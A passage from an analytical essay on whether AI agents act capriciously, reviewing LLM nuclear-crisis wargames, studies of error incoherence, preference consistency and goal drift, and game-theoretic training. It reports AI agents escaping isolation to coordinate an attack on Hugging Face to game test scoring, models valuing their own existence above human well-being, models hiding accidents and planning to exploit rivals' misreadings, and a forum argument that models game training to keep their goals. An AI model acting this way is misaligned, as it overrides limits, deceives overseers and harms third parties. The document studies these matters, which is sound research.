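The simulation's scoring scale could have exaggerated Gemini's gap. Neighbouring actions are further apart on the scale in nuclear war than in conventional war, so a small change of mind counts as a mismatch more often at the nuclear end. But Claude and Gemini acted at similar average levels, so the scale can't explain the difference between them.

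The other is a rule that sometimes made a nuclear-level move one to three steps more extreme than the model had chosen. This happened 46 times, or in about 7 per cent of all actions. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced and chose an action worth 725, and the accident rule raised it to 1,000. Payne treats this as a surprise attack by a leader with a reputation for restraint. Gemini's inconsistency seems to be real, however, because it also fell short of its announcements far more often than the other two models, and accidents only made actions more extreme.

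### An unpredictable leader in the script

Payne's appendices provide another explanation for what Gemini wrote. Before each game, each model received a profile of the leader it was to play. Alpha's president was cautious and deliberative, while Beta's premier was "Known for unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing" and had a decision style of "Intuitive with bravado". Alpha's intelligence briefing also called the premier erratic and rated his predictability as low.

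Gemini's remarks about itself closely repeat this profile. In one, it called its "intuitive with bravado" style a tool it used intentionally. Payne also quotes a remark about an "unpredictable reputation" as an example of Gemini's thinking, but his footnote shows that it came from Claude, playing Beta against a copy of itself. Before Beta's leader did anything, rivals had also read that he was erratic, which may have lowered their ratings of his credibility.

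Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. The results partly support him. GPT-5.2 received the same profile when it played Beta but hardly ever treated unpredictability as a strategy. In its game against itself, Gemini also wrote about exploiting a "madman" image while playing Alpha, whose profile did not suggest this. The profile may have supplied much of the language, but some models used it far more than others. Comparing Gemini's signal-action gaps as Alpha and as Beta would show how much the role mattered, but Payne's tables combine the two.

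A model's stated reasons are also weak evidence of why it acts. Payne had the models write their assessments before choosing an action and fed the text into the final step, so they couldn't invent an explanation afterwards. But a model may still not act on what it has written. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its restraint was losing it territory and then held back again. Foster's models similarly explained why they ought to mix and then didn't.

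An earlier tournament by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros doesn't support the idea that Gemini is erratic by temperament. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games. According to Payne's summary, Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous, and Claude was flexible. Payne sees parallels with the crisis games, but Gemini's play in the tournament was ruthless in a way that opponents could learn to predict.

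The models in the crisis games were also from earlier generations than those Foster tested, and Payne asks whether the patterns will persist in later ones. Foster found that Gemini 3.8 Flash, a later model in the same line, always chose the likelier of two options when it had no source of random numbers. If Gemini 3 Flash was similar, its changes in behaviour during the crises probably came from the details of each situation. Payne's appendix also attributes the variation in how far Gemini escalated to context, not randomness. In his example, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of a game. Gemini had been told in the scenario that the side that struck first would probably survive and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

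### Opponents who never gave in

Gemini's record of 4 wins in 12 games against other models is weak evidence that madman tactics don't work. A model with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer about one time in five.

The simulation also gave these tactics little chance to work. Payne's list had eight options for giving in, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. When a model used tactical nuclear weapons, its rival took a milder action on the next turn in only 4 of 28 cases. Each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted, so a threat could influence a later turn but not the current one. The rules also awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, which rewarded escalating past a rival more than scaring it.

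Human leaders with a reputation for madness have a poor record too, but their opponents sometimes concede. The simulation also had no dominant agent. The two sides were roughly equal, since Alpha had more nuclear weapons and Beta had the larger army.

### What rivals made of each other's gaps

The models had to infer why a rival did not do what it had announced, much as the households have to interpret the water system's log. They had the announcements and actions from the last five turns and a record of earlier major betrayals.

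At the lower levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels, most of its actions went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a deliberate plan to build trust while the stakes were low and exploit it when they were high. GPT-5.2 attributed the gaps to "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude couldn't predict or control its own escalation. Payne calls this projection, since GPT-5.2 itself valued consistency.

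But GPT-5.2's interpretation is harder to rule out than Payne suggests. He appears to sort the turns by how extreme Claude's action was, which would produce part of the pattern even without a plan. If a player's actions vary randomly around its announcements, its most extreme actions will tend to be ones that exceeded what it announced. In the passage Payne quotes as an admission of the strategy, Claude explains only why it went further than it expected its rival to go, as the prompt required, and doesn't mention its own announcement.

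Rivals also made the opposite mistake and read accidents as deliberate. When an accident made a move more extreme, only the model that made the move knew it was unintended. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 described its opponent as having a consistent bias towards escalation. Although the models were prompted to consider it, none ever told its rival that a move had been an accident. Some planned to exploit the misunderstanding, and after one of its own accidents GPT-5.2 wrote that it now had a "madman" window.

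### One model with and without a deadline

GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour more than any other model in the simulation. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and its most extreme action in each game had a median score of 175, which corresponds to moving nuclear weapons forward without using them. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and the median rose to 900, in the range of threats to destroy the enemy's cities.

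A single stable goal could explain both kinds of behaviour. A leader who wants to avoid nuclear war but also keep territory can wait while turns remain. On the last turn of a game it was losing, GPT-5.2 wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", then used a nuclear weapon and won. Borah's kings similarly took little from the shared pool until the final round.

The deadlines may not be the whole explanation, because they came with different scenarios. In one, the players were told that losing would end their government and that they must consider all options. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario.

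In either case, the change was far from random. GPT-5.2 played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, and used nuclear weapons in nine of those games. It used them in one of the six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. A rival who pooled the games might have concluded that it attacked on a whim.

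## How consistent are the goals of trained models?

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Many arguments about AI risk assume the opposite, that a very capable system would single-mindedly pursue a well-defined goal. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because humans are the smartest animals, yet they often undermine their own goals.

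Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with an informal survey of scientists he knew. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, living things, famous people and organizations. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Within each category, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

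The judges mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. It asked how well a single fixed goal could explain an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour matched a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Critics pointed out that an entity can score well on one measure and badly on another. A thermostat has one simple goal and a large company has hundreds, so the thermostat scores better on the first measure even if the company's departments never work against each other. A water system that traded off the harvest, the reservoir and the fish at fixed rates might also look incoherent because it has several goals.

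Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that people may see less coherence in a smarter entity because they understand fewer of its actions, just as the households in the valley might mistake a hidden plan for caprice. He added that a less coherent agent can be more effective. He roughly estimated effectiveness by multiplying an agent's ability by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. By that formula, an agent with an ability of 100 that wastes half of it achieves five times as much as one with an ability of 10 that wastes none.

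### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace the judges' opinions with a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks many times and worked out how much of each model's error stayed the same from one attempt to the next. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual results scatter around the model's own average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from this scatter:

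error incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if every attempt makes the same error, and 1 if the attempts are right on average and all the error comes from variation between them.

Suppose a household should get two hours of water a day. Two systems each give it too little on average, and both have a total error of 0.10.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily grant | 1.7 hours | 1.9 hours |
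| Typical deviation from that average | 0.1 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Bias² | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Total error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Error incoherence | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected shortfall over 90 days | 27 hours | 9 hours |

A household with a storage tank would be better off with System B, because it could save water from days with large grants for days with small ones. Without a tank, it might prefer System A. If the daily grants follow a bell curve, System B gives less than an hour and a half on about 9 per cent of days, compared with about 2 per cent for System A.

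### Thirty attempts at each task

The researchers ran the experiments in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models, all since replaced by newer models. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and real software faults from SWE-bench. Other questions were about the models' own attitudes, for instance towards being shut down, and the answer that safety researchers would want counted as correct. The team collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

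In SWE-bench, automated tests check each attempted repair, and every test either passes or fails. If a model fails a test with probability p, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p), so error incoherence for that test is 1 − p, the chance that a fresh attempt would pass. When error incoherence is high, trying again would probably fix the failure.

On every type of task, models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This doesn't follow trivially from models reasoning longer about harder tasks and making more random slips on them, because more failures don't automatically mean more error incoherence. A test that a model fails 10 per cent of the time has an error incoherence of 0.9, while one that it fails 60 per cent of the time has an error incoherence of 0.4.

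Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task to control for difficulty. They split the attempts at each GPQA question by the median amount of reasoning, and the attempts at each SWE-bench task by the median number of actions. The longer attempts had much higher error incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

Long reasoning may accompany inconsistency without causing it, since a model that is undecided between two answers may both reason for longer and answer differently each time. When the team used a setting that allows more reasoning, accuracy improved, and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

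In one example, Sonnet 4 had to choose between two answers to a question about being disconnected, and it switched between them on almost every attempt. This example was chosen because its variance was among the highest in the set. Still, someone who asked the question only once could have reached either conclusion about the model's goals.

Combining several attempts makes the errors more consistent. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions in groups, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. If System B averaged ten independent proposals before opening the valve each day, its variance would fall from 0.09 to 0.009 and its total error from 0.10 to 0.019. System A's total error would fall only to 0.091. Averaging works for decisions that a system can draft repeatedly before acting, but it can't undo a release of water that has already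 happened.

### Do larger models make more consistent errors?

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU questions grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were also more coherent on the easy questions, but on the hardest questions error incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

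The team also used an artificial task to test whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface by taking small steps downhill, and recorded 20,000 runs of it. They trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate the program's steps. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

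A network with the wrong goal would end up at the same wrong place from every starting point, which would count as bias. If it aimed for the right place but couldn't keep moving steadily towards it, its endpoints would be scattered around that place, which would count as variance. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to sustain long sequences of coherent actions. The networks always chose their most likely output, so the scatter came from the different starting points, not from random sampling.

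### Objections and replies

Because error incoherence is a share, it doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias² of 0.000001 has an error incoherence of 99.9 per cent, even though it makes almost no errors, while a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0.

Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken program but answered the other by arguing that high error incoherence is still good news, because any wrong goals the model pursued would differ between copies and over time. This argument is less reassuring about a dominant agent, which may need only a few steps to do harm.

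A more serious objection is that wrong answers on a test are not goals. A model that always gets the same chemistry fact wrong has a bias, but it isn't pursuing a rival objective. In the artificial experiment, the small networks missed the lowest point because they imitated the program badly, and nothing suggests they were aiming for another point. The questions about shutdown come closest to measuring goals, but the answers are only self-reports. A model hiding its goals could also answer well throughout the tests, so researchers would measure only its random slips.

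In the blog post that accompanies the paper, Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can measure about open-ended or hidden goals. Sohl-Dickstein argued that trends measured in existing models are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. That is a good reason to measure trends in how stable models' goals are, but nobody has shown that models whose test answers vary more also have less stable goals.

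Critics also argued that the paper selectively emphasized the effect of size, since in most of the experiments larger models' errors were at least as coherent as those of smaller ones. With Gemma 3 on MMLU, for example, error incoherence fell as size increased in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that intelligence and incoherence rose together in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. But one of those two is his 2023 survey of people's opinions, so only the artificial experiment measured AI systems. He agreed that the relationship is complex and considered the finding about longer reasoning much more robust.

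The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the systems that could produce a sequence of outputs consistently optimize one goal. Critics replied that systems that write grammatical English are also rare in this sense, yet training produces them easily enough. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that almost any interesting property is rare in this way and takes hard work to achieve.

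AI companies are doing some of that work, since they want models that can finish long and difficult projects. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this reduces total error without affecting whether the remaining errors are consistent. It may well affect both, because a model that changes course halfway through a long project is unlikely to finish it.

The researchers revised their wording after the criticism. The abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR, titled *The Hot Mess of AI*, uses "incoherence" and describes models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" and applies the finding to the models' failures. One of the researchers acknowledged that the old term had caused confusion because it also suggests other things, such as how many errors a model makes.

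The blog post used to call the results "evidence" about future AI failures and now calls them "a piece of evidence". Both versions of the abstract predict that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The revisions narrowed the description of what the team measured much more than this forecast.

### A perfect randomizer gets the same score

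High variance can also be a sign of good play. Suppose the valley's water system inspects each household with probability 0.35, as it promised. If an inspection counts as 1 and no inspection as 0, with 0.35 as the target, the system has no bias and a variance of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. All of its measured error is variance, so its error incoherence is 1.

A second system might have no inspection policy but inspect on 35 per cent of days, because a drive for control happens to prevail on those days. Its error incoherence would also be 1. No number of repeated trials under the same conditions would distinguish the two systems, because their inspections have exactly the same statistics.

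A change in conditions could distinguish a strategic randomizer from a system with conflicting drives. If the penalty for cheating rose, the randomizer could publish a lower inspection rate and still deter cheating. The other system would have no such reason to change its rate.

Error incoherence can also be 0 in an agent whose goals are badly incoherent. A water system whose three drives produce a cycle of preferences might still answer each question the same way every time, so its answers would have no variance. The cycle appears only when someone compares its answers to different questions.

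### Do a model's preferences fit together?

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, for many different pairs. They asked about each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first option.

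They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome's value follows a bell curve around an average, and the language model chooses whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. If one outcome averages 1.0 and another 0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the language model should choose the first about 76 per cent of the time. The better such scores predict a language model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

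Larger models had more coherent preferences by this measure. The researchers also drew sets of three outcomes and checked whether the preferences among them formed a cycle. The probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for a model that decided every comparison by tossing a coin. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they grow. They also reported alarming findings, including that models valued their own existence above human well-being.

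The low rate of cycles is impressive, but the test may have been fairly easy. More than a quarter of May's students chose in a cycle, though he had designed their options so that different qualities favoured different options. Three outcomes drawn from a varied list of 500 will often have an obvious order. A model could rank such outcomes consistently and still have no settled way to weigh closely matched goals.

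### Making the better option better

If an agent prefers A to B, it should normally still prefer A if A is improved. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses this principle for a stricter test. The researchers took 146 outcomes from Mazeika's list and produced three worse and three better versions of each, changing only the feature that made the outcome desirable. The resulting ladder might run from a treatment for a mild rash to one for a fatal disease. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, checked the ladders, and the researchers dropped those that failed, which left 100.

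They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question 20 times. Each pairing of a ladder with an outcome gave a seven-point curve showing how often the model chose each version over that outcome. A curve passed only if it never went down as the versions improved. The table gives the share of curves that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
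|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped more than size did. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and Mini did best in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the methods companies use to train small models from larger ones may make the small ones more coherent, but say this needs more research.

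These numbers look worse than they are, because a single small dip makes a whole curve fail. If each of a curve's six steps independently had a 91 per cent chance of going up or staying level, only about 57 per cent of curves would pass. But the test is lenient in that a flat curve passes, so a model that rejected all seven versions every time would get full marks on that comparison.

The result therefore doesn't mean the models have no preferences. It is compatible with Mazeika's finding if models reliably rank very different outcomes but are inconsistent about small improvements. In the valley, a system like this would reliably put a town's drinking water ahead of an ornamental pond. But a farmer who repaired a leak to make her request more attractive might lower her chances.

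### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

Mazeika's team found that rewording or translating their questions made little difference. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead changed the task around the question. The model made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script, or with no task. They tested five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected more than 1.2 million choices.

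One experiment asked five models to compare pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 15, on traits such as which had better "vibes", more beautiful people or a more interesting culture. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the rankings from every pair of settings and found significant differences in 37 per cent of these comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but greater capability evidently didn't remove the effect.

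In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes like Mazeika's. The broad order of different kinds of outcome stayed much the same in every setting, but the order within each kind varied substantially. The exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model treats as equal to a given amount of another, also changed, by a median factor of 2.47. If a water system valued one field of beans at 10 hours of reservoir water when writing to the valley council, a change of that size would make it value the field at about 25 hours, or about 4, when writing to a farmer.

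The changes followed a pattern, so a person who knew the setting could still predict many of the answers. All five models rated poorer countries more favourably in the video script than they did on average, and richer countries more favourably when they had no task. Trhlik and colleagues argue that preferences measured in one setting shouldn't count as fixed properties of the model.

It is less clear that the goals themselves changed. A model that writes a Reddit post may have a stable aim of writing convincingly, and so choose what a typical Reddit user would choose, as a novelist does for a character. The setting also affected some answers about which country has the higher life expectancy, which is a factual question, so at least part of the effect has nothing to do with values. But people who receive water according to those choices would face the same inconsistency whether or not the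 model's goals changed.

### Holding on to a goal through a long task

All of these preference studies measure isolated choices, while an agent running a reservoir would have to keep the same goal through thousands of them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. They put four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held.

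In one version, the agent kept receiving news and emails that favoured the opposite goal. An agent told to cut emissions might read that rival funds were earning more, or that its own investors were unhappy. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal. The researchers measured drift by how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent spent in line with its goal. If the share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift score was 0.2.

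When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Drift fell significantly when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". Some of the drift under the plain instructions may have been deference, since a human fund manager whose investors kept complaining might reasonably conclude that they wanted a different strategy.

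Another version avoids this ambiguity. The instructions gave the agent its main goal but told it to pursue a different one first, for example to make profits until the fund reached a certain size and then cut emissions. Nobody pressed it to continue with the temporary goal. The researchers measured whether it bought the right shares after the switch and sold the old ones. The longer the agents had pursued the temporary goal, the more they drifted from the main one, although the amount varied greatly between models.

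Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. With supporting software, it kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. These models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current ones.

Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns as the record of the task got longer. An agent that drifts for this reason doesn't become erratic. If the valley's operators told the water system to ration strictly until the reservoir refilled, it might keep rationing after that because its record contained months of refusals. The households' log would show a steady policy, and only someone who had read the original instructions would know that the system had drifted from its goal.

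## Which source does AI training make more likely?

Over a huge number of attempts, training adjusts an AI model towards whatever earned a better score. Habits that lower the score tend to disappear, while habits that don't affect it can survive by accident. A model should therefore learn to randomize if being predictable lowered its score in training, and should end up with consistent goals if being inconsistent did.

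### How poker programs learned to mix

Being predictable is a disadvantage in poker because players hide their cards. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) explains that if a program bet only when it held the best possible hand, its opponents would quickly catch on. A chess program doesn't have this problem because both players can see the whole board, so it can just look for the best move.

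Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe how their program Pluribus learned six-player Texas hold'em without any records of human games. It started by playing at random against copies of itself and improved through counterfactual regret minimization. After a practice hand, the program reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done, which was possible because it had access to every copy's strategy. It added the difference to a running total for each action, called the action's "regret", and then chose actions with higher regret more often.

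A simple version of the method works in the river game. Suppose the fugitive takes the safe bridge and finds the pursuer there. The rocky bridge would have given him a 0.9 chance of survival, so the regret for that bridge rises to 0.9 and he takes it next time. If she is waiting there too, the regret for the safe bridge rises to 1. He now chooses each bridge in proportion to its regret, so he takes the safe one with probability 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The pursuer learns in the same way, so his probability of taking the safe bridge keeps changing, but its average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium value of 9/19 (about 0.47).

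In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, low average regret for both players guarantees that their average strategies are close to equilibrium. Under a rule in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), if neither player's average regret exceeds 0.01 a round, neither could gain more than 0.02 a round by switching from their average strategy. Pluribus had no such guarantee with six players, but it still beat a group of 13 professionals over 10,000 hands. Darren Elias, another professional who lost to it, called its use of mixed strategies its major strength and said that most people can't randomize so consistently.

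Brown and Sandholm also had to guard against the reasoning that led Gemma to settle on one action in Foster's experiment. In rock, paper, scissors, a program that looked only one move ahead might always play rock against an opponent who mixes evenly, and the opponent could then switch to paper. They therefore designed Pluribus's search to allow for the other players changing their strategies, which favours a more balanced mix of actions.

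Later systems have learned to play games with far more hidden information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a board wargame in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces and strong play requires a lot of randomizing. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned a bonus for every win, so he would probably have found any pattern in its play that was easy to exploit.

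Elaborate methods aren't always necessary to train strong play in games with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a program only for winning a strategy game in which players can't see everything. After seven days of training, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. The program relies on searching for good moves during the game, so an agent may also be able to work out a good strategy when it needs one.

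But a program that plays against itself always has an equally strong opponent, and a dominant agent usually doesn't. Brown and Sandholm point out that in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium mix only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while paper wins every time. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in six-player poker, where a regret-minimizing player was the hardest to exploit but won only modest amounts from opponents who weren't playing an equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program for two small poker games that uses earlier hands to exploit an opponent's mistakes. If the valley's water system learned by dealing with forty weaker households, its training would favour this sort of exploitation over randomizing.

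### What language models are rewarded for

A language model first learns to predict text. If 70 per cent of similar passages continue with A and 30 per cent with B, it scores best by predicting those odds. Later training scores the answers it produces instead. If A is right in 70 per cent of cases, B is right in the rest, and the model can't distinguish the two, always answering A scores an average of 0.70. Answering A 70 per cent of the time and B otherwise scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. This may help explain why Jang and colleagues found that a model got worse at following stated odds with each stage of assistant training.

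Most of this training involves no opponent, so a model that gives the same correct proof every time loses nothing by being predictable.

Researchers are beginning to add games to training. *GameSmith* (2026) is about scaling up self-play by generating new zero-sum games. *SpinGPT* (2025) describes a small language model trained on poker hands from a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a model reads a table of payoffs and writes down a probability for each action. Its reward is 1 minus a measure of how much the players could gain by deviating. Since the model never has to choose an action, it could earn the maximum reward and still be unable to act with the probabilities it wrote down.

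Even training against an opponent doesn't always reward unpredictability. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes training a defender against an attacker that tries to provoke harmful replies. The defender's rate of harmless replies settled near 100 per cent. An attacker gains no advantage from being able to predict a defender that always replies safely.

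### Conflicts that training can leave in place

A language model learns from texts by millions of people who wanted different things. Developers then reward it for being helpful, avoiding harm, getting facts right and finishing tasks, and these aims sometimes conflict. The model can score well by learning which aim matters most in each setting, without learning a general way to trade them off. This could produce preferences that change with the setting, as Trhlik and colleagues found.

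Training that scores each reply separately also puts little pressure on a model to treat people alike. Suppose a grader gives 8 out of 10 to a well-argued reply that grants a farmer water, and 8 to an equally well-argued refusal. A model that grants one farmer's request and refuses her neighbour's identical one still averages 8. The grader would have to compare the two replies to penalize the difference. Developers could add such comparisons, but the farmers have no way to make them do so.

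A company may also run thousands of copies of a model at once. The copies start out identical, but each builds up its own record of conversations and tasks. A copy that has spent a week handling complaints may drift from its instructions differently from one that has spent the week refusing requests. A household that dealt with a different copy each day might mistake them for a single erratic system.

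*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more radical argument that training can't control a capable model's goals at all. According to the essay, a model that detects it is in training will try to score well whatever its goals are, because training would otherwise change it. Its goals then make no difference to its score, so training doesn't select for any particular goal. The goals could also shift several times as training replaces the model's internal workings with better ones.

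If this is right, it supports arbitrary goals more than incoherent ones. Each finished model might pursue its own goal steadily, so the households would see behaviour change suddenly when the company installed a new version. The argument also applies only to models that plan around their own training. Training can still shape a less capable model's goals, because those goals can affect its score.

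### Why dominance makes inconsistency cheaper

Among equals, an agent with conflicting goals risks becoming a money pump, but weaker players can seldom exploit a dominant agent in this way.

Suppose someone who understands the conflict can take 2 units a day from the agent, and removing the conflict would use up 0.5 units a day in time and effort. If rivals can exploit the conflict on half of all days, the agent loses an average of 1 unit a day and should remove it. If its only opponents are households that can exploit the conflict one day in twenty, the agent loses an average of 0.1 units a day and does better to leave it alone.

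Dominance therefore weakens the pressure to be consistent, as it does the pressure to randomize, but it doesn't create any conflict between goals.

Dominance also does not protect an agent from wasting its own effort. The water system that let its beans die ended up worse off even though nobody took advantage of it. Incoherence should therefore last longest where it harms the agent's results least, which may well be in its treatment of people who hardly affect those results. An agent that had to beat strong rivals to become dominant might also keep the consistency it learned from competing.

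### Long tasks reward a steady aim

Training on long projects should make models more coherent. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of abandoning its aim at each step, it has about a 37 per cent chance of keeping that aim for 100 steps. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent raises this to about 90 per cent. Over 1,000 steps, a model with the lower risk has a 37 per cent chance, while one with the higher risk almost never finishes. Rewarding only finished projects therefore strongly favours the more coherent model.

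This pressure applies within a project. A model could learn to stick to the goal of its current task and still apply different priorities to the next one. The water system might plan a whole season consistently for one farm, then use different priorities for the neighbouring farm.

A capable agent might also resolve its own conflicts. After losing the beans, the water system could decide how much weight to give the harvest and keep to that. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an agent "efficient" if it never makes a mistake that people can predict. If the households could predict that the system would waste water in the same way next year, it wouldn't be efficient in this sense. An efficient agent might still have conflicts that people couldn't detect. The definition also gives no reason to think that training will produce an efficient agent.

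### About 700 agents with a shared aim

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence of sustained, coordinated behaviour by AI agents. OpenAI was testing its agents on computer-security tasks, and some of the tasks could not be completed as instructed. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the incident.

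METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files over several days. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass tasks they couldn't solve. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Of 533 agents already active in the group, over 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. Their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, but separate copies with different histories can evidently pursue a shared aim for days.

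This doesn't show that AI agents in general have coherent goals. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent, working on similar tasks. The ones that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task, so their aim depended partly on the situation. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and found that these agents were often unreliable. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

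### Learned madness, dice on request and plans nobody can follow

A coherent agent could learn madman tactics from the many written accounts of Nixon and his imitators. Gemini wrote like a madman in Payne's crisis games, where its assigned character encouraged this, but that doesn't show it had learned to benefit from the tactic. Further training would strengthen the tactic only if it earned reward, and a reputation for irrationality is of little use to an agent whose threats people already believe. Prompting for such a character therefore seems a more likely cause of madman behaviour than a strategy the agent worked out itself.

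Deliberate randomizing is easier to acquire, because a model doesn't need to be trained like a poker program to do it. Foster's models followed stated odds closely once they had a source of random numbers. Future agents will probably be able to use one whenever they see a reason to, such as when planning surprise inspections or facing equally strong rivals. A dominant agent won't have such a reason in most of its dealings with weaker players.

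Ordinary training for greater ability also makes plans that people can't follow more likely. As an agent becomes more capable, it considers more options that people wouldn't think of. Arbital calls this cognitive uncontainability. In the strong form, people might not recognize a solution even if they saw it in advance, just as a person in the 11th century couldn't have understood the blueprint for an air conditioner.

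How surprising an agent's plans can be depends on the problem. Tic-tac-toe is too simple for a superhuman strategy, and an agent that only had to divide a fixed water supply equally would have little room for surprising plans. One that also managed crops, trade and people's reactions would have much more. But an agent with a complicated plan might still apply a simple rule to the households if they weren't important to the plan.

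### Present models and far more capable ones

In current language models, incoherent goals are a more likely source of capricious treatment than deliberate randomization or madman tactics. The incoherence probably arises mostly because models act on different priorities in different settings, and ordinary mistakes add to it. Confidence in this judgement is moderate because several experiments have found that the setting or a small change in the options affects models' choices, but most of those choices were hypothetical.

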